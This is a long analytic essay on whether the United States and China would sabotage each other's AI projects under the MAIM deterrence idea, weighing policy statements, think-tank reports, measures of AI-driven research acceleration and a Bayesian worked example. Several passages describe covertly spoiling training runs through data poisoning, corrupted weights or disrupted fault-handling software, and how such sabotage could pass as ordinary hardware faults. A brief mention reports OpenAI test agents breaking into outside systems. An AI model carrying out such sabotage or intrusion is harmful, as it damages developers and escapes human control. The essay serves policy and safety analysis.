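The Trump administration set out its policy in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. In its opening, Trump declares that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to MAIM, a bid for dominance should provoke a rival into threatening sabotage. But three days after the plan came out, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai.

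Beijing may have seen little new to fear in the plan. The administration mostly used "dominance" in a commercial sense, and wanted as many countries as possible to use American chips, models and standards. Its plans for China's AI were to enforce chip controls more tightly, including by checking where chips end up, and to press allies to adopt matching rules. It also told the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and called for military data centres that could withstand the most capable state hackers. These measures go beyond trade to spying and self-defence, but the plan contains no threat to interfere with a Chinese project, and it does not discuss AGI.

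Congress has been more willing to use the term AGI. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including AGI. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop, examine what potential adversaries are doing, and report to Congress early in 2027. It could consider intervention against a rival as part of that work, though ordering the study does not amount to threatening one.

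Advisers describe the danger much more strongly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warns in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that AGI would overturn most of the assumptions behind military planning. He imagines AI designing new biological weapons in minutes, and swarms of drones killing a government's leaders overnight. He adds that building a nuclear weapon requires enrichment plants and leaves radiological traces, while AGI requires computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities already have. If he is right, a government would have strong reasons to stop a rival's project but would have trouble finding it. No American law or official strategy publicly makes that case.

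### What Trump and Bessent say

Trump and his officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which makes their remarks easy to misread. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump said that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was talking about today's American AI industry, and the remark does not show that he expects a system far beyond human ability.

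In the same speech, Trump described AI as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. He did not warn China, whose president was chairing the meeting.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also defended the limits on chip sales and on renting chips abroad, and said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry.

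Bessent is describing harm that existing models can do, and he expects the United States to stay ahead. Neither belief gives Washington much reason to attack. If officials expected China to overtake the United States within a year, they would probably sound more alarmed, though they might hide their alarm to avoid frightening allies and investors.

### How Chinese plans treat AGI

In April 2023 the Politburo, the about two dozen people who lead the Chinese Communist Party, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations usually give this as "artificial general intelligence". But *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose", which would describe an ordinary chatbot, so the Politburo may not have meant human-level AI.

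Later plans put more weight on using AI. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting these targets would not require building AGI.

In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four ways of interpreting Chinese policy to judge whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four and is still changing. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

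China's companies and ministries may want different things, which would help explain why their statements about AI differ. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named a more ambitious goal, superintelligence. The government controls much of what these companies need, including land, electricity, state finance and permission to import chips, so it could quickly back their ambitions if it changed its mind. American analysts might therefore underestimate a Chinese AGI project if they relied on official plans, or infer a national effort that does not exist if they relied on company speeches.

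### Chinese leaders and scholars on rivalry

President Xi Jinping mostly talks about sharing AI. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At a later summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

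His diplomats make similar points. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told visiting American political figures on November 13 that the two countries should talk more about AI and stop treating so much of it as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

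These statements suggest that Beijing mainly fears being excluded from chips, markets and rule-making. They also serve its interests, because a country that is behind gains more from sharing than the leader does. But Beijing could also say the same things if it feared American superintelligence, since sharing the technology would address that fear too.

China's debate about deterring a rival's AI is much harder for outsiders to follow than America's, but Chinese writing on deterrence in general already contains the idea behind such a policy. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese military scholars, says deterrence (*weishe*) serves both to dissuade an opponent from doing something and to persuade it to do what the deterring state wants. American strategists usually call the second purpose compellence. A threat to wreck an AI project unless its owner stopped would combine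 the two, so a Chinese officer could propose one without a new theory, though the textbook does not show that anyone has.

Chinese scientists have discussed red lines for AI that would apply to everyone. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The behavior this rules out is close to the recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter. The scientists hoped governments would agree to the limit and verify compliance, and did not propose sabotage as the penalty for crossing it.

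Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also argues for cooperation. In HK01's *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*, he accepts that there will be some competition, but asks why the two countries should not mainly cooperate on AI. He calls it a joke to approach a field devoted to intelligence with attitudes as stupid as fear, suspicion and confrontation. Cui was speaking at a public conference, where a retired ambassador would be unlikely to discuss attacking American data centres, whatever his former colleagues thought.

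### The dispute over strikes on Chinese data centres

The most open American discussion of attacking China's AI came from Stokes, in a part of his report that assumes AGI is imminent or already exists. He considers what a "laggard state" could do if its rival reached AGI first. One option, quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), is to "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by sending people in or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He adds that conventional weapons can destroy data centres, and raises the possibility of striking before China finishes building AGI.

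His formal recommendation is milder. It is only to hold the exercise on when and how Washington might intervene, and participants could conclude that Washington never should. RAND has already run exercises about AGI crises, as Predd and colleagues describe, but a government exercise could use secret intelligence and involve the officials who would have to act. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and creating diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI.

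At an online event on September 3, a week after publication, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then considered what the science meant for policy. Press coverage focused on the strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that bombing data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

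Most of the coverage gave little attention to the scenario Stokes had in mind, a surprise Chinese breakthrough that put the United States behind. American models are currently some months ahead. Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country would first have to turn it into economic growth, influence over information or new military capabilities, and might fail because the system cost too much or could not do the necessary tasks. AGI might also escape its makers' control or upset their politics. If he is right, a rival's breakthrough is less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and there is less to gain from attacking. Stokes also expects that AGI might emerge so gradually that nobody could say when a country had it, which would make it hard to decide when to strike.

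Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, replied in an editorial that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". The editors argued that the world's digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. They noted that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, had later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas might enter government the same way.

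The editors were right that people move between American think tanks and government. But they took Stokes's remark about reasoning from science to policy as an admission that he had meant from the start to influence policy, and so missed the comparison with nuclear weapons. They also wrote as if CNAS had called for strikes, when it had recommended an exercise.

Neither text is state policy. Stokes worked in the Obama administration and has no authority over Trump's. CNAS is a private organisation. The White House was preparing to receive Xi when the dispute broke out. Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its editors are often more combative than Chinese diplomats and cannot make commitments for the government. On September 28 a foreign ministry spokesman called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to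 The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The dispute could still affect what governments do. Because China's system closely supervises discussion of war, Chinese officials might assume that a former White House official had permission to speak. Americans could just as easily mistake an angry editorial for a warning from Xi. Either mistake would make a government think it was in more danger.

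### Riding out a rival's lead

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller reject the idea that the United States has to hold China back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, which they published in April 2026, starts from the danger that an all-out race would create if both governments believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. A country can "ride out" a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to strike back. Its leaders then have less reason to fire first, or to launch on a warning that may be false.

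For AI, this would mean a network of developers and data centres that could keep working after an attack, and military capabilities designed to counter whatever a rival's AI made possible. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whichever country leads, and to leave future American leaders as many choices as possible. They do not offer this approach as a way to win the race or slow it down.

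The earlier test shows how this could work. Suppose Washington sees a 30% chance that China will dominate it, thinks an attack would halve that risk, and counts domination as a loss of 100. The attack would prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than the expected loss of 10 from attacking. If better defences would limit the harm from a Chinese lead to 50, Washington would be safer without an attack, and attacking would prevent an expected loss of only 7.5, so it should hold back.

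The strategy depends on the defences being ready in time. If superintelligence let one country invent weapons faster than others could counter them, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, resilient data centres would not help much. Frelinger and Mueller's approach makes more sense if AI changes the balance of power over years. Most of the preparations would be useful anyway, since criminals and accidents can also disable a data centre.

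RAND does not speak for the government either, and it publishes conflicting views. Five weeks after the Rideout paper, it published the model in which Root found that both countries would choose sabotage in a single-round game. A Chinese reader could find support in RAND's publications both for the view that Washington should never need to attack and for the view that attacking is its best strategy.

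### Talks between the two governments

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November and discussed AI on each occasion.

| Date | Occasion | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Summit in Beijing | The leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI |
| September, before the summit | First AI talks, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Beijing called the exchanges candid and constructive |
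| Late September | Summit at the White House | A continuing dialogue, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents |
| November 19 | Meeting in Shenzhen | An understanding on human control of military AI, according to Bessent |
| November 27 | Date set for the next round of AI talks | No public account found |

The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on the term. Chinese officials have mostly continued to say "AI".

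In September the White House said the next exchange would happen by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed November 27, and that the two teams had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter. A news search found no report of whether the meeting took place. It may have been delayed, or it may have been a routine meeting that neither side publicised. A round in December would still keep to the fourth-quarter agreement.

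In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents.

The two governments have not said what counts as a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings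 Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

If OpenAI's runaway test agents had hit a Chinese company in July, Washington could have used such a channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, and Beijing would have had some reason to wait before retaliating. But Washington would have to know about the incident to report it, and Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. Beijing would also have to believe that the attack was an accident, even though a saboteur would claim the same thing.

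Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen not to let AI act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to conventional operations could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not protect AI projects, because it would still allow a missile strike on a data centre if a human ordered it.

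Neither country has so far announced a promise to leave the other's AI projects alone. The closest commitment is a voluntary United Nations norm, endorsed by both in 2015, that states should not use cyberattacks to damage each other's critical infrastructure of any kind in peacetime. China's Volt Typhoon intrusions since then show that the norm does little to discourage preparations for such attacks.

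Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But the same belief may give China less reason to sabotage American AI development.

### What public words reveal

Taken at face value, these statements support the explanation that leaders do not believe MAIM's premise. American officials describe a contest for leadership that they expect to win. Chinese officials want AI in factories and offices and complain that the United States is trying to shut them out. Neither government says publicly that it might lose its independence to the other's AI.

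A threat must be communicated to deter anyone, so the absence of public threats suggests that neither government is trying to deter the other openly. Either could still warn the other privately, and the meetings between Bessent and He Lifeng would be a convenient place to do so. Public silence is weaker evidence about covert sabotage, because a government planning it would have good reason to say nothing. Even a hint would help the target prepare, as Robert Johnson warned in 1964.

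Officials can also act on fears they do not publish. BIS justified the chip controls of October 2022 mainly by China's military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction, and the regulations gave no hint of concern about AGI. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a report by WIRED, traces key work on the controls to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched risks to human survival at Oxford. Key members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT was released that November.

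Friendly meetings are weak evidence too. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging. But in June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold nuclear talks, and the United States soon joined the bombing.

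## How much the absence of sabotage proves

The lack of any known sabotage is strong evidence of restraint only if a government already had reason to attack and the public would probably have found out. If American and Chinese leaders have not yet faced the danger that MAIM describes, their behaviour so far is weak evidence of how they would respond to it. And if a careful saboteur can make an attack look like an engineering fault, either government may already have sabotaged the other without the public knowing.

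### Has anyone reached the trigger?

The most important trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does research fully autonomously instead of only assisting human researchers, as it does today. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if a recursion sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

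Anthropic already has more AIs at work than the illustration does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. But people were still in charge of this work, whereas the AIs in the illustration do world-class research by themselves.

Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research and development people still do, using an index based on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or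 above.

None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human help. Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the rating, so the 26% is hard for outsiders to check.

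OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. This is also assisted research, because people still set the company's research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

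### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

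METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this share is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its previous level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they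 would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. As of September, the company had found no sustained doubling. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, according to a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

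Doubling the pace of research falls far short of recursive self-improvement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Whether a doubling leads to a recursion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each stage of progress doubles the speed of research, and the first stage takes 12 months. If every stage requires the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and all of them are finished within two years. If each stage requires twice as much work as the one before, every stage takes 12 months and progress never runs away. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next year, but Infobae reports that METR was not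 confident about this.

Nobody is known to have reached the trigger for sabotage defined in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so sabotage was not yet to be expected. The paper's appendix gives another possible red line, highly sophisticated cyberattack capability. China could argue that American AI has already crossed this line, because OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If it was a red line, there is no sign that anyone enforced it, which is modest evidence against MAIM.

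Beijing might also become alarmed before recursive self-improvement begins. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept to their old pace for a year, the gap would grow to 19 months if American developers moved twice as fast as before, and to about 12 months if they moved 1.4 times as fast. These figures assume that Chinese developers neither copy American methods nor use AI to speed up their own research, though they will probably do both. Delaney thinks that if AI takes off too fast, China may be caught unawares, and if it takes off too slowly, the United States may never get a decisive lead. A sustained doubling of the American pace could fall between the two, because China would have time to notice it and perhaps a reason to worry.

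### Could a rival tell?

A government would act on what it could see of its rival's progress. Anthropic's acceleration was hard to see from outside because much of the evidence came from unreleased models. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

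*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Almost all the public evidence comes from what companies choose to release, which is patchy.

Chinese spies may know more about American AI progress than the public does. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Anthropic used Slack messages to measure how much of its research Claude leads, so an intruder who could read them might be able to make a similar estimate. If Chinese leaders have such information, their restraint is somewhat better evidence that they aren't yet alarmed.

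### Would sabotage show?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a saboteur could quietly spoil a training run by poisoning the data, corrupting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or disrupting the software that deals with faulty chips. The saboteur could be a hacker, or an insider acting willingly or under threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to recognize.

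Faults are also very common. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. If a saboteur had caused 10% more, or 42, the engineers might have blamed bad luck or a bad batch of chips, since chance alone could easily change the total by about 20. They would have restarted training from the last saved copy of the model each time, as usual.

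But 42 more interruptions would have delayed the run by only about half a day. Meta kept the run going more than 90% of the time, so it lost at most about five days to all its interruptions together. To delay the run by a month, a saboteur would have had to cause more than 2,000 extra interruptions, about five times the normal number, and the engineers would certainly have looked for a cause.

Sabotage that makes a model worse is easier to hide than sabotage that stops a training run, because the developer may blame its own choice of data or design. But developers train small models first to predict how well a large one should perform, so they would notice a large shortfall even if nobody could explain it. They might miss a small shortfall, but it would probably delay them by only a few weeks.

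Sabotage that seriously slowed a country's AI should show up in its results, even if the cause stayed hidden. To slow American AI, a saboteur would have to hold back several competing companies at once. Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their old pace in 2026, so it is hard to believe that anyone was holding that company back much. China's developers are harder to judge. They have stayed a steady distance behind the Americans, as one would expect without sabotage, but this could also be true if they had made up for minor sabotage.

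Both the attacker and the victim would have reasons to keep sabotage quiet. An attacker who takes credit invites retaliation and helps the victim work out how the attacker got in. A company about to sell shares, as Anthropic is, would rather not announce that foreign agents had ruined its newest model. It has to tell investors about serious problems, but if it did not know the cause, it could honestly report a technical delay. The victim's government might also prefer silence, because a public accusation would create pressure to retaliate and could reveal how its spies had identified the culprit.

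Governments do sometimes make intrusions public. China accused the National Security Agency of hacking its time service, and American agencies accused China of the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Both accusations came well after the intrusions began, and past cyber sabotage often took about five years to become public. If somebody corrupted a training run in 2026, the public might not hear of it until 2031.

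The public record is therefore good evidence that neither country has bombed the other's data centres or shut them down for months. It is much weaker evidence against small, covert interference.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how the two conditions combine. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose that someone starts out 50% sure that a government would sabotage a rival that came near superintelligence. If no rival has reached the trigger, even a government willing to commit sabotage would probably not have done so yet, so the person thinks there was a 90% chance of hearing nothing. If the government would never do it, the chance of hearing nothing is 98%. (The other 2% allows for an attack for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan, or a false accusation that people believe.) The belief becomes

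(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48

The person was 50% sure before and is now 48% sure, so the silence has taught them almost nothing.

Now suppose that the rival passed the trigger a year ago. A willing government would very likely have attacked by now, and the person thinks the public would probably have heard about it, so the chance of no public report of an attack is only 30% if the government is willing. The person's belief that the government is willing falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.98), or about 23%.

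The table adds two cases between these extremes.

| Situation | Chance of silence if the government would sabotage | Chance of silence if it would not | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger not reached | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| 25% chance that the rival passed the trigger a year ago | 75% | 98% | 43% |
| Trigger passed a year ago, and attacks usually become public | 30% | 98% | 23% |
| Trigger passed a year ago, but attacks usually stay hidden | 82% | 98% | 46% |

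The last row assumes a 90% chance that a willing government attacked during the year, and that only one attack in five becomes public in that time. The chance of hearing about an attack is then 18%, so the belief falls only to 46%, even though the trigger was passed a year ago. The absence of known attacks is informative only if a willing government would probably have attacked by now and the attack would probably have become public.

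The conclusion also depends on how confident a person was to begin with. Someone who began 80% sure would be 79% sure in the first case and 55% in the third. People who disagree about MAIM today will therefore keep disagreeing until the trigger is reached.

The evidence from 2026 best fits the first row, or perhaps the second for someone who suspects a laboratory is hiding a breakthrough. The lack of known sabotage so far should lower an undecided person's estimate by only a few percentage points.

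### Three ways to read the restraint

If there has been no sabotage, the two governments might now regard each other's AI projects as off limits, might not yet be worried enough to attack, or might already be deterring each other. These explanations lead to very different expectations about the future.

If restraint is a lasting norm, both governments will hold back even when they are frightened, as nuclear powers have held back from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Delaney observes that a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside today's norms, but cyberattacks are already normal. A norm might therefore prevent missile strikes on data centres but not the hacking of training runs. Any such norm is also untested, because neither government has had to keep to it while believing its survival was at stake.

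If the governments have held back only because they aren't worried, their restraint could end quickly. Washington's approval of H200 sales and Beijing's reluctance to accept the chips both suggest a lack of alarm, but opinions about AI can change within weeks, and presidents can be surprised as quickly as specialists have been. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Within about two months, Anthropic itself went from finding no sustained doubling to declaring its threshold met.

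The remaining possibility is that MAIM is already working, and that developers or governments are avoiding the most dangerous research because they fear an attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. But Amodei said he wanted to let safety measures catch up, and President Trump disagreed with him. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, which would be odd to announce if it expected this to provoke sabotage.

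A government's stated reasons are not conclusive. Delaney notes that if the United States gave in to Chinese threats, it might say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. He also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might not believe a private threat. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that deterrence requires that each side's readiness to attack be common knowledge. The two governments' public statements show no sign of this, so deterrence is the least convincing of the three explanations.

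A lack of worry fits the evidence best, perhaps along with a norm against open attacks. The clearest way to find out would be to watch what happens when a developer is about to automate its research fully, which on Epoch AI's scale means moving from AL4 to AL5:

- If there is a lasting norm, the developer goes ahead, and the rival government protests, negotiates or imposes trade measures, even though its leaders are plainly afraid.
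- If the rival was merely unworried, its behaviour changes abruptly once it understands what has happened. It makes threats that it never made before, or the developer's systems start to fail.
- If deterrence is working, the developer stops just short of AL5, although it could go further.

A developer might also stop because it was worried about safety. Safety was probably the reason if it resumed after solving its safety problems, whereas it had probably feared an attack if it resumed only after moving its chips to hardened or dispersed sites.

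Outsiders would need access like METR's to know that a developer had reached AL5, and by then the rival government might have only months to decide what to do.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of when the trigger will arrive suggest when the absence of sabotage might start to count as evidence. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it might still need people to set its goals, and companies often miss their targets.

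Delaney's 60% forecast is for sabotage itself, that "China will take MAIMing actions to avoid being disempowered". It applies only if China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it.

The lack of attacks so far barely affects this estimate, because there is little sign that Chinese leaders expect any such thing yet. The forecast would also be hard to score, because it has no deadline and a judge would have to know what Chinese leaders privately believed and whether the attacks had delayed American developers by six months.

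One publicly checkable question could be, "Before January 1, 2029, will the United States government publicly accuse China of a cyberattack or physical attack that damaged an AI data centre or training run in the United States?" A similar question could cover Chinese accusations against the United States. Neither would count attacks that stayed secret. A forecaster who saw a 20% chance of an attack by that date, and expected Washington to accuse China publicly in one case in five, should answer 4%.
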